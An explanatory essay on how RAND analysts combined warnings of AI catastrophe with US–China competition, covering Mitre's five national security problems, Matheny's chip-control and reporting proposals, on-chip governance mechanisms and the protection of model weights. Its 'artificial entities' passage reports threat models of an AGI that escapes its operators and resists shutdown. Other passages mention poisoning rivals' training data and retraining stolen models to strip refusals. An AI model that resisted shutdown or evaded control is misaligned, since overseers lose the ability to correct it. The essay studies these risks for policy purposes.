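# How RAND combined warnings of AI catastrophe with US–China competition

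## The two concerns and RAND's statement of the conflict between them

The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit American research organisation founded in 1948 and based in Santa Monica, California. It studies public policy, mostly for US government agencies, in fields ranging from national security to health care and schools. Since 2023 its analysts have written extensively about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and have repeatedly raised two concerns. The first is that AI systems might cause enormous harm by escaping human control, helping untrained people build weapons, or setting off a war. The second is that China might overtake the United States in a technology that could decide which country is stronger for decades.

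In the catastrophic-risk framing, advanced AI is chiefly a possible cause of mass harm, whoever builds it, while in the competition framing it is chiefly a source of national power, which the United States or China will gain first or use better. Some measures appeal to people with either concern. For example, a laboratory that guards its best model against theft keeps it from both the Chinese military and terrorists. On other measures the two framings conflict, most clearly over the pace of development. Moving fast adds to the danger if the threat is the technology itself, but slowing down adds to it if the threat is a rival getting there first.

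RAND had both concerns on its agenda before the present debate began. When Jason Matheny became its president in the summer of 2022, his short list of priorities included the competitiveness of democracies and the prevention of technological disaster, according to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022). In a review of its work at the end of 2024, RAND (2024) listed how the United States and China could "compete without catastrophe" among the most critical questions of the day.

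### Who does the work, and who pays for it

Matheny is an economist and technologist. He came to RAND from the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security. Earlier, he was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. RAND (2022) announced that he would become president and chief executive on 5 July 2022, and he still held the post in May 2026, when RAND (2026) named a new head for its National Security Research Division. His proposals to Congress in 2023 already combined the two concerns.

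Much of the AI work comes from a division called RAND Global and Emerging Risks. In March 2026, RAND (2026) listed the division's subjects as including the rapid advance of AI, the revolution in biotechnology and "intensified strategic competition", so the same managers oversee work on both concerns. Matan Chorev, a former State Department official, has run the division since then. Its first director was Jim Mitre, who spent more than a decade in the Defense Department and served as executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. In January 2026, RAND (2026) promoted him to chief research officer, responsible for setting priorities for all of its US research.

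Two centres in the division specialise in AI. RAND formed the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) on 1 October 2025 by merging its Technology and Security Policy Center with the Meselson Center, which had worked on biological threats. CAST's researchers study how to secure the most advanced AI systems, how AI could help someone misuse biology, and how governments can use computing power, in RAND's words, "as an instrument of AI policy." Joel Predd, a senior engineer, directs the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which grew out of an initiative he and Mitre launched in December 2023. Its purpose, according to their paper *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, is to work out how the US government should respond if artificial general intelligence emerges. Its staff have run hundreds of simulated crises with policymakers and industry leaders, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of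 AGI*.

Most of RAND's money comes from public sources. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year. About $185 million came from the Air Force, the Army, and the Pentagon's central office and other national security agencies, and about $91 million came from foundations and other contributors. The AGI centre draws on operating income and gifts to its division. RAND lists Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn among the division's philanthropic supporters. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations.

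In October 2023 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. The entry in its grants database, Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, lists the gift under potential risks from advanced AI. Matheny put part of it into a new research centre on China. A later gift of $6 million, which Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* lists under the same heading, went to the centre that has since become part of CAST. Money given out of concern about AI risk has therefore helped pay for research on China. This makes the overlap between the two concerns in the published work less surprising, though it isn't evidence that donors shaped anyone's conclusions.

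RAND authors contradict one another in print on these questions, so a claim in a RAND paper is best read as the view of the people who signed it. Mitre and Predd describe their own initiative as "fueled by debate and disagreement". RAND witnesses who testify before Congress speak for themselves, as a footnote in Mitre's testimony states. The standard notice on RAND's publications is narrower and distances them only from the opinions of clients and sponsors.

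### AGI, compute and the controls on chips

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. RAND authors acknowledge that they use the term loosely. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), the political scientist Karl Mueller calls it shorthand for a broad range of systems considerably more advanced than today's, and says he is "not particularly wedded to a specific definition." Mitre and Predd go further and allow that the threshold may be unknowable. They treat AGI as a technically credible possibility because, they argue, a government that assumed otherwise would have no ideas ready if it turned out to be wrong.

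Developers train and run AI models on compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. A model stores what it learns in training as a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Governments can control chips and weights more easily than algorithms, which people can carry in their heads. Chips are physical goods from a small number of firms, and weights are stored on particular machines that someone can guard.

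Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries or require a licence for it. For AI the goods that matter are the chips themselves and the equipment for making them. The main American steps up to early 2026 were these:

- **7 October 2022.** The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires licences for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of tools for making advanced chips.
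- **17 October 2023.** The bureau tightens the rules to catch chips that Nvidia, the leading maker, had designed for China to fit under the first limits.
- **2 December 2024.** The bureau restricts high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and adds 140 entities to its trade blacklist.
- **13 January 2025.** The Biden administration announces a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which also covers the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announces in May that it will withdraw the system.
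- **April to August 2025.** The government requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, then agrees to grant licences, and then arranges to take 15 per cent of the revenue.
- **8 December 2025.** President Trump says he will allow sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25 per cent share.
- **13 January 2026.** The bureau moves applications to sell the H200 to China to case-by-case review.

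### Five hard problems

In February 2025 Mitre and Predd published a paper on what AGI would mean for American national security. Mitre presented its argument to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March. In his written testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), he asks what the US government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers at the touch of a button, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. He argues that the government would face five problems.

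He calls the first "wonder weapons". AGI might suddenly yield a capability so strong that whoever has it first gains a decisive military advantage. His example is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that a single attack would leave the enemy unable to strike back. He calls such an attack a "splendid first cyber strike", after the term in nuclear strategy for a first strike that disarms the other side. Three months later he gave a talk, which SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises for defence analysts. In it he added the example of a tool that could accurately predict how complex situations will turn out, and acknowledged that neither kind of system existed yet.

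The second problem, "systemic shifts", is slower. AGI might change what makes a country powerful, and with it the global balance of power. Mitre points to three contests in modern warfare that AGI could tip either way: hidden forces against the sensors that look for them, a few precise weapons against many cheap ones, and central command against command by units in the field. He draws on a history of military innovation by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose lesson is that adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. That lesson is hard to reconcile with the concern about a wonder weapon, which gives a state reason to care about being first, even by a few months. If a state expects systemic shifts instead, it should care more about getting AI into the hands of its soldiers, officials and firms, and could accept being second. People who agree that the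 United States must out-compete China can thus disagree about what the competition consists of, and a policy that gains a few months' lead is worth far more to those who fear a wonder weapon than to those who expect systemic shifts.

Mitre also warns of "empowered nonexperts". AGI might act as what he calls a "malicious mentor", taking an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware, and explaining each in its context. He acknowledges that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, and that the physical work has always stopped more people than the theory. But he thinks that barrier is weakening too, partly because AI agents can now carry out some of the tasks themselves.

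Under the heading "artificial entities," Mitre considers an AGI autonomous enough to count as an independent actor in world affairs. An AGI that programs well could "break out of the box" and operate across the internet without human direction. It could also be misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its designers did not intend. The extreme case is loss of control, in which the system's objectives give it a reason to resist being switched off. For this last point, Mitre cites computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 Senate testimony and no RAND research.

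The last problem is instability. Governments and companies racing for AGI could cause the conflict they hope to deter, even before anyone has built it. According to Mitre, the risk depends on what leaders believe about whether AGI is feasible, whether the first to reach it will gain a lasting advantage, and how close their rival is. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive weapon might strike pre-emptively, and it might be wrong on every point. Mitre compares the danger to the miscalculations feared in the Cold War, but he does not predict such a war. He later examined six ways AI might lead to a major war, with Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and Lily Hoak. RAND's autumn 2025 newsletter reported that they judged all six unlikely to trigger one directly, because nuclear deterrence and leaders' ordinary caution would still apply.

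Mitre does not divide the five problems between the two framings, but four of them can be sorted by whether an American lead would remove the danger. If the United States were certain to reach AGI years before China and to use it better, wonder weapons and systemic shifts would largely become American advantages, so they belong to the competition framing. Empowered nonexperts and artificial entities would remain just as dangerous, because an American model can instruct a terrorist or escape its operators' control as readily as a Chinese one can, so they belong to the catastrophic-risk framing.

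Instability is part of both concerns. It comes from the rivalry that the competition framing describes, and the harm at stake, a war between nuclear powers, is the kind that the catastrophic-risk framing is meant to prevent. Certainty of an American victory would not remove the instability and might make it worse, because the side that expects to lose has the strongest reason to act early.

Chase and Marcellino (2025) reached nearly the same division in a second RAND paper, *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, by asking instead where Washington and Beijing have reasons to fight, compete or cooperate. They found reasons to cooperate on all five problems, but on three of them they also found reasons to compete or fight.

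| Problem | Mitre's main example | Framing | US–China incentives, in Chase and Marcellino's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A cyber strike that prevents retaliation | Competition | Competition, conflict and cooperation |
| Systemic shifts in power | AI upends the balance between hiding and finding forces | Competition | Competition and cooperation |
| Empowered nonexperts | A "malicious mentor" for weapon-makers | Catastrophic risk | Cooperation only |
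| Artificial entities | An AGI that resists being turned off | Catastrophic risk | Cooperation only |
| Instability | Mistaken beliefs about a rival's progress lead to a first strike | Both | Cooperation and competition |

The agreement is suggestive, but Chase and Marcellino took their list of problems from Mitre and Predd, so they could hardly have found a different set. They also write about shared incentives, which fall far short of an agreement between the two governments. They expect deep mutual suspicion between the governments and think cooperation will need deliberate diplomacy. The table's categories also overlap. A strike that knocked out a country's critical infrastructure would cause mass harm whoever launched it, and Mitre expects wonder weapons to lead to proliferation and faster racing.

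### How a remedy for one problem worsens another

Mitre argues that a government cannot work through the five problems one at a time, because progress on one may undo progress on another. He only hints at this in his written testimony, but he made it explicit in his June talk. He had already illustrated it in a May 2025 interview with RAND, where he warned against any strategy that would "over-optimize for any one" problem.

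Mitre gave two examples. The first was a call by some Americans for the government to build AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. To someone whose aim is an American lead, he said, that "makes perfect sense." It would ensure that any wonder weapon was American. But a national crash programme is hard to hide and easy to read as a bid for dominance, so it might spur China to race too. The United States would then have its lead, but also greater instability.

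Others had called for a moratorium on developing such systems until their makers are certain they can control them. This would address the danger of losing control of artificial entities, because they would not be built until then. But if only the United States stopped, China or some other country could move ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon.

The two warnings rest on different assumptions about China. The warning that an American crash programme would intensify the race matters most if Chinese laboratories and ministries could still go faster. The warning against a moratorium assumes that China would carry on while the United States stopped. It would not apply to a moratorium that China joined and that each side could check the other was keeping, so much of the dispute is about whether such checks are possible.

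The remedies may also defeat their own purposes, a problem Mitre does not mention. If an American crash programme provoked a Chinese one, the Chinese programme would reduce the lead that the American one was meant to secure. If a moratorium left the field to less careful developers abroad, a rogue AI could still escape from one of them, so even someone concerned only with catastrophe would have a reason to care who is ahead. RAND's writing on AI relies heavily on this last argument, which is a large part of why it moves between the two framings.

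Mitre presented the examples as possibilities, without citing history or attaching probabilities, although other RAND authors have since modelled racing with game theory. His two examples, a crash programme and a full stop, are extremes that are easy to criticise, and most of what RAND authors have recommended lies between them. Export controls are harder to judge. They could lengthen the American lead by holding a rival back, without making American laboratories go faster, but they could still harm stability. Chase and Marcellino report that Xi Jinping has publicly accused the United States and its allies of "containment, suppression, and encirclement", and a Chinese leader who thinks in those terms is unlikely to see chip controls as a safety measure.

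### Mitre's rubric

Mitre's testimony proposes that the Defense Department, which was then starting work on a new National Defense Strategy, use the five problems as a rubric for judging any proposed strategy. It makes no recommendation for or against chip controls. In the video that goes with the testimony, Mitre suggests three practical steps. Officials should learn what the current technology can do. They should give military operators access to AI, with enough compute to experiment and look for possible paths to a wonder weapon, which is the only compute policy in the statement. They should also plan for contingencies, and he names one for each concern: a loss of control, and a technological surprise in which "the Chinese get ahead."

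The rubric is useful because it requires advocates of a crash programme to address instability and advocates of a moratorium to address China. But it assigns no weights. If a strategy helps with wonder weapons and makes war somewhat more likely, the rubric shows the conflict but not how to resolve it, so two officials could fill it in identically and still disagree about what to do.

Cibralic (2026), a philosopher writing for RAND, addresses this conflict in *The Strategist's Dilemma* using a distinction from Thomas Nagel. Some reasons apply to everyone. For example, anyone has a reason to reduce suffering because suffering is bad. Other reasons apply to a person because of a particular role or tie, such as a president's duties to American citizens. National leaders facing advanced AI have both kinds of reasons, and Cibralic, like Nagel, doubts that any amount of thought will resolve the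 tension between them. She argues that leaders should first rule out certain strategies because of the risk of catastrophic and irreversible harm, rather than simply weigh the two kinds of reasons against each other. They may then make trade-offs for their own country's benefit, but only among the strategies that remain.

Applied to Mitre's problems, this principle would rule out any strategy that failed on the catastrophic ones, and a lead over China would count only in choosing among the rest. An official who believed that a Chinese lead would itself be a catastrophe could accept the principle and still favour racing, so the principle alone does not settle whether to race. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement another way, calling for a global security architecture that would keep enough stability among competing states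 for constructive work to go on.

None of these authors says outright how the trade-offs work out for the measures that RAND people have urged on Washington, such as chip controls, protection for model weights, preserving the American lead and talking to Beijing. For a RAND author who fears catastrophe, the rivalry with China may provide an argument that Congress will listen to, but it may also leave less room for the restraint that the author would otherwise recommend. Did the two framings strengthen or weaken each other in what RAND authors went on to propose?

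## The view that the same controls serve both aims

On 19 April 2023, nine months after he took over at RAND, Matheny argued in testimony to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee that the two concerns support each other. In his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny 2023), he gave export controls on chips, reporting duties for companies, checks on cloud customers and security rules for laboratories a single aim: "to prevent bad actors from having access to advanced AI systems." The term "bad actors" covers a Chinese military laboratory and a terrorist cell but not an American company that loses control of its own model, and Matheny never mentioned loss of control in the statement.

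At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a senator asked Matheny what kept him up at night. Matheny said he feared that people would use AI to develop cyber weapons and biological weapons for which there are no reliable defences. He thought the models they used would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American chips and equipment. If so, keeping American technology from a rival is largely the same task as keeping dangerous capabilities from everyone else.

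The argument has a stronger version than he had time to give. The models capable of the worst harm take the most compute to train. A few firms in the United States and allied countries make the chips, so Washington can decide who gets them. A rival that cannot buy enough chips cannot train such models, and neither can a terrorist group, which has far less money and nowhere to hide a data centre. American companies will still build such models, so the government should require these companies to report, guard and test them. Senators who worry only about China or only about AI can therefore vote for the whole package.

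Four weeks before the hearing, a group of AI researchers and executives had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. Senator Mike Rounds said he thought a pause was the greater risk because competitors would use it to get ahead. Matheny answered that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to negotiate, and that he wanted democracies to keep the lead. He then argued that safety rules would help them keep it, because allies look to Washington for guidance. His best argument for a pause was also based on the rivalry. He said American laboratories needed time to improve their cybersecurity before an adversary stole their models.

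### Why governments can control chips

At the hearing Matheny compared data, algorithms and compute to the three legs of a stool, with talent as the floor. Compute is the easiest of these for a government to control, because customs officers can stop chips and auditors can count them. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, which use so much electricity that the site is hard to hide. Taiwan's TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, so rules for a handful of companies can affect nearly every buyer.

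The amount of computation used to train a model also roughly predicts its abilities, and a regulator can know that amount before training ends, when nobody can yet inspect the abilities themselves. Matheny pointed out that AI lacks the signatures that intelligence agencies normally use to tell benign from malicious work. A hospital and a weapons laboratory may run the same chips in the same kind of building. That is a reason to control the chips rather than try to detect misuse, but it also means that a simple ban will deny chips to hospitals.

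### The proposals one at a time

The first measure on Matheny's list was strong export controls on leading-edge AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chip controls limit how many large models Chinese laboratories can train, and the equipment controls make it harder for Chinese factories to produce substitutes. The controls help against misuse only where the danger would have come from a country subject to them. Their competitive effect doesn't depend on their safety effect, since denying chips to Chinese developers would preserve an American lead even if those developers were as careful as American ones.

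Matheny wanted to soften the ban by licensing benign uses of chips "that can be remotely throttled if need be." A Chinese hospital could then buy good chips, and someone outside China could slow them down if they turned up in a military laboratory. The same throttling could in principle slow a dangerous training run in Texas, but Matheny proposed it as a condition of export, so it would not apply to American users.

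His proposal for reporting was almost the reverse. He wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He suggested thresholds of more than 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, 10²⁷ bit operations for a training run and 100 billion parameters for a model.

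The middle figure, the threshold for a training run, is in bit operations. These are usually taken to reflect the length of the numbers a chip handles, so one operation on 16-bit numbers, a common size in training, counts as 16. On that reading, the threshold is about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs at most about 10¹⁵ of these a second, so a thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of that speed would take about five years to reach the threshold. The government would therefore have learned who was assembling the hardware long before any such run could finish. The threshold for finished models was easier to reach, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had passed it in 2020 with 175 billion parameters.

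A reporting duty of this kind would do little against China directly, though officials could see from the reports which American models a thief would most want. The duty would not stop anyone from building anything. Its main value is that the government would learn what American companies are building, which would be just as useful if China had no AI industry.

Screening by cloud providers serves both aims more evenly. Someone who cannot import chips can rent time on them over the internet, so export controls leave a gap unless providers check their customers. Matheny wanted the Defense Department to write "know your customer" rules, like those that banks follow, into its cloud contracts. At the hearing he said providers should screen all their customers, whether or not the work was for the Pentagon. A provider must identify a customer before it can tell whether that customer works for the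 Chinese army or a criminal gang. The rule would serve one aim without the other only if it covered foreigners alone, because an American extremist could then rent chips without being screened.

Matheny proposed placing the same screening duty on AI developers, along with cybersecurity requirements to prevent the theft of large models. These requirements serve both aims. He also told the senators that the government should be able to stop developers from freely sharing tools above a certain size and capability. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, Chinese laboratories and terrorists can both download them, so any limit on publication works against both.

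The last two ideas were what he called "moon shots", meaning research that might not succeed. One was to embed controls in AI chips that would prevent anyone from developing a large model without security safeguards. Of all his proposals, this one best fits the claim that one measure can serve both aims, because the controls would apply equally to laboratories in California and Beijing that used the chips. The other was a general method for evaluating the security and safety of AI systems before deployment. Evaluation would do little to hold China back, but it is the only proposal that would directly test whether an American model is dangerous.

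In RAND's published overview of his testimony, Matheny also proposed slowing progress elsewhere through adversarial attacks, which use inputs crafted to make a model fail, and data poisoning, which plants corrupt examples in the data it learns from. This proposal fits badly with the argument that the same controls serve both aims. It might help the United States compete, but it would also make Chinese AI less reliable, which someone worried about accidents should not want.

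### Building the rules into the chips

Nine months after the hearing, Gabriel Kulp and six RAND colleagues took up the idea of chips that enforce rules themselves in a working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (January 2024). Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, presents these controls as a way to help achieve American goals for governing AI and discusses two mechanisms that could limit how people use American-designed chips. The subtitle is narrower, referring to technical features that might justify exempting advanced chips, and the computers that contain them, from the export rules.

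One mechanism is offline licensing, in which a regulator issues a digital licence that allows a particular chip to perform a set amount of computation. The chip checks that the licence is genuine, counts the computation it performs, and stops or slows down when it reaches the limit. The owner can load each new licence by hand, so the chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection. The regulator can refuse to renew the licence if the chip has disappeared from its registered site or the owner is training a forbidden model.

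Whether offline licensing serves competition or safety depends on the terms of the licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sets out a simple design. Its title refers only to export rules, but its abstract presents offline licensing as a way to prevent unregulated training of potentially dangerous models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp co-wrote, suggests that chips able to report their location could help owners prove they had not diverted the chips to restricted buyers, and could also help governments keep advanced hardware from terrorist groups.

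The other mechanism, known as a fixed set, limits networking. Chips in the same set exchange data at full speed but can communicate only slowly with chips outside it. Training a very large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that the limit therefore stops a buyer from joining many small purchases into a cluster big enough for frontier training. A fixed set doesn't require a regulator to issue renewals, but it does much less about models that already exist. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a small set could still run a stolen or published model.

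Kulp and his colleagues analysed the threats such controls would face and how an attacker might compromise them, then described protections that could counter the attacks. The basic difficulty is that the buyer has physical possession of the chip, and a government that buys thousands can sacrifice some to learn how to defeat the controls. In his 2025 paper, Kulp still treats much of the implementation as an open question.

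Estimates of how long the work would take differ because they assume different standards of security. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* claims that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support offline licensing within a year through an update to their firmware, the built-in software that runs them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives a similar time for fixed sets, but adds that building the limit into the chip would make it more reliable. It also warns that users could evade a limit on computation by splitting the work across systems, so regulators might need to check many systems together. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* acknowledges that some mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure. A version developed quickly might deter a smuggler but is much less likely to stop a determined state.

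Critics also object to giving an outsider control over someone else's hardware. The blogger struct (2024) compared the RAND design to digital rights management, which publishers use to stop people copying films and music. A second critique, *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, warns that a third party could monitor chips and shut them down remotely, and that the controls might mainly protect companies' intellectual property. Foreign governments have an even stronger reason to object. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including remote shutdown, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The features that would persuade Washington that a chip is safe to sell also make Beijing suspicious of it. Matheny's scheme for benign uses works only if Chinese customers will buy the throttled chips.

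### What the argument needs to be true

The case for the package assumes that dangerous models are large. That was a reasonable rule in 2023, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. A fixed threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models each year, while repeatedly lowering it catches more and more harmless ones. As a result, compute controls are better at restricting the newest capabilities than those that were advanced a few years ago.

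This view also assumes that governments can keep chips from the people they mean to exclude. CSIS cites estimates that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips reached China through grey markets, and reports allegations that Huawei obtained over two million chips from TSMC through front companies. How much the controls slowed China is disputed, but controls that leak this much could still help the United States compete while failing as a safety measure. Competition is relative, so the United States can lose track of many chips and still have far more than China. Much smaller leaks could defeat the safety aim, since one reckless developer with enough chips for one dangerous model could cause a disaster.

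Matheny's belief that the danger would most likely involve stolen American models or exported American hardware matters even more, because chip export controls don't limit American firms, which can buy as many chips as they can afford. If the controls succeed, a larger share of the most advanced work takes place in the United States, under whatever rules apply there. Supporters can fairly say that fewer frontier developers are easier to watch, but somebody still has to watch them. Nearly all of the case for safety at home therefore depends on the package's domestic half: reporting, screening of all customers, security at the laboratories and evaluation before deployment.

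A government could adopt one half of the package without the other. Matheny proposed to carry out most of the domestic half through the Defense Production Act and Pentagon contracts. A president could use these tools without waiting for Congress, but the next president could drop them just as quickly.

### What became of the two halves

The Biden administration at first pursued both aims. It tightened the chip controls six months after Matheny's testimony, and on 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act much as Matheny had suggested. Companies had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests and the measures they took to protect the weights. They also had to report clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Matheny had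 proposed a threshold of 1,000 chips, so the order let far larger clusters go unreported.

The rest of the domestic half advanced more slowly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, rather than screen everyone, and report those who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber use. In September it proposed a rule requiring developers to submit their reports every quarter. Its new AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before and after release, but the companies took part voluntarily.

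Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized either rule. That June the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and assigned it to assess both American and foreign systems. The center kept the voluntary agreements, and in September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish model weights, partly so that American models would become the world's standard. Two years earlier, Matheny had wanted to limit publication to keep powerful models from competitors.

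Some of the domestic controls have returned at state level. A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require them to pass a test before they release a model.

Chip controls have had setbacks too, because the Trump administration began allowing sales of stronger chips in return for a share of the revenue. But they still have vocal supporters in Washington. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June that export policy had fallen short of what was needed to preserve the American advantage in compute. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, comparing chip sales to "selling rockets to the Soviets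 during the moon race," which assumes that the problem is which country wins.

Several of Matheny's ideas that could have served both aims now appear mainly in bills about China. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reviews recent proposals to close gaps in the export rules. One, the Remote Access Security Act, deals with foreigners who rent controlled chips over the cloud, which is the foreign part of customer screening. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require security mechanisms in advanced chips before export, possibly including periodic checks on their location. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had presented on-chip controls more broadly, saying they could help safeguard the development of advanced AI, with export enforcement as an especially promising early use (CNAS 2024). By December CNAS (2024) was recommending that the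 Commerce Department exempt chips with approved features from new export restrictions, to give manufacturers a reason to develop those features. Export policy supplies the money and legal authority for these features, so it will probably also determine what they do.

### Triolo's objection

Paul Triolo, a consultant who has followed Chinese technology policy for many years, thinks this narrowing began well before 2023. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, he traces the American controls to two sources. One was compute governance, the proposal to control AI development by restricting hardware, which first became popular among people working on AI alignment. The other was American officials' enthusiasm for "choke point technologies", which few suppliers make and an adversary cannot easily replace. He argues that in 2021 and 2022 the concern that anyone might misuse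 AI narrowed to a concern that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse it or reach AGI first.

Triolo accepts that the proponents may have been right to worry about terrorists, but he argues that applying the idea almost exclusively to China was a mistake and that nobody properly assessed the consequences. He puts the damage to the chip industry in the hundreds of billions of dollars and also cites China's retaliatory limits on critical minerals. Worse, in his view, the controls obstruct an international safety regime, which cannot work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies.

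The objection applies directly to RAND, which The Cairo Review essay lists with OpenAI and Anthropic as a major supporter of compute governance. Triolo also says that former officials of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology drove the Biden administration's work on export controls. Matheny, the centre's first director, left the White House only about three months before the October 2022 controls. However, Triolo's evidence consists of the order in which ideas developed and the connections between people, and it cannot show that officials would have acted differently without the safety argument. By his own account, interest in choke points was a separate influence, and it might well have led to the same controls.

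The best reply begins with the fact that in April 2023, after the change that Triolo describes, Matheny wanted American companies to report their training runs and cloud providers to screen every customer. At least one leading advocate, then, had not reduced the idea to a policy against China. Including states also makes sense for safety, because governments are better able than terrorists to turn AI into weapons, and American law cannot make a Chinese laboratory adopt safeguards. Triolo himself writes that Chinese firms released advanced models in late 2024 and early 2025, some without guardrails against helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If Washington cannot regulate such developers, limiting their chips is one of the few ways it can affect what they build.

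That reply is a good defence of the package Matheny proposed but a weaker defence of current policy, because the federal government dropped the mandatory rules for American developers but kept the chip controls. The reply also depends on the controls stopping developers who lack safeguards, and Triolo cites the same Chinese models as evidence that the controls did not stop them.

One of his own remedies has a serious problem, though. He wants talks with Beijing and a revived international process for testing models, and either could include the domestic measures that Matheny favoured. He also wants the whole industry to move to open models eventually, so that no government has to guess how close its rival is to AGI. Publishing the weights would reduce that uncertainty, but it would also give the most capable models to the terrorists whom he thinks advocates of compute governance were right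 to worry about.

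## Protecting model weights from theft

People worried about AI catastrophe and people worried about competition with China can both support protecting model weights from theft, but this conflicts with Triolo's proposal to publish the weights. Matheny asked Congress for such protection in 2023. In the autumn of 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask what attempts at theft they knew of and how they defended themselves. In a sentence that Alper reports for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Khanna wrote that the theft of an advanced model by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a click.

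### What a thief gains

Stealing a model's weights avoids the high cost of training it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), whose lead author is Sella Nevo, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief could therefore have generated more than 11 trillion words with a stolen copy of GPT-4 for the $78 million it took to train the model.

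The thief also escapes the company's supervision. A company that offers a model over the internet can block dangerous requests and close a suspicious customer's account, but it can do neither when a copy runs on someone else's machines. The thief can retrain the copy until it no longer refuses anything. The company cannot recover the copy, because the thief can duplicate it. Nevo and colleagues count one case, and arguably a second, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

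Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January, eight months before the best Chinese laboratory could match it working alone. If someone copies the weights to a Chinese server in February, that lead disappears immediately. It returns if the Americans finish a better model in June, but the stolen model can help Chinese researchers write code and run experiments, so they may need less than eight months to catch up. They may also steal the June model. A single theft eliminates the American lead for one generation of models, but spies who keep their access could hold it near zero for years.

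Chip controls reduce the harm from stolen weights. A laboratory with a tenth as many chips can run about a tenth as many copies, so the United States would still get more work out of the same model. That partly addresses concerns about national power, but it offers almost no reassurance about an engineered plague, since one copy may be enough to advise the people making it.

The two concerns also require protection for different lengths of time. Once Chinese laboratories have surpassed an American model, there isn't much competitive reason to guard it. But if the model could help someone make a biological weapon when it was new, it can probably still do so two years later, unless defences against such weapons have improved.

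### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

Nevo directed RAND's Meselson Center, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study. Matheny co-wrote an interim version in 2023. In an interview about the work for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nevo stressed the danger from future models more than from existing ones. Nevo said it was plausible that models would matter greatly to national security within two years, for example because someone could misuse them to develop biological weapons.

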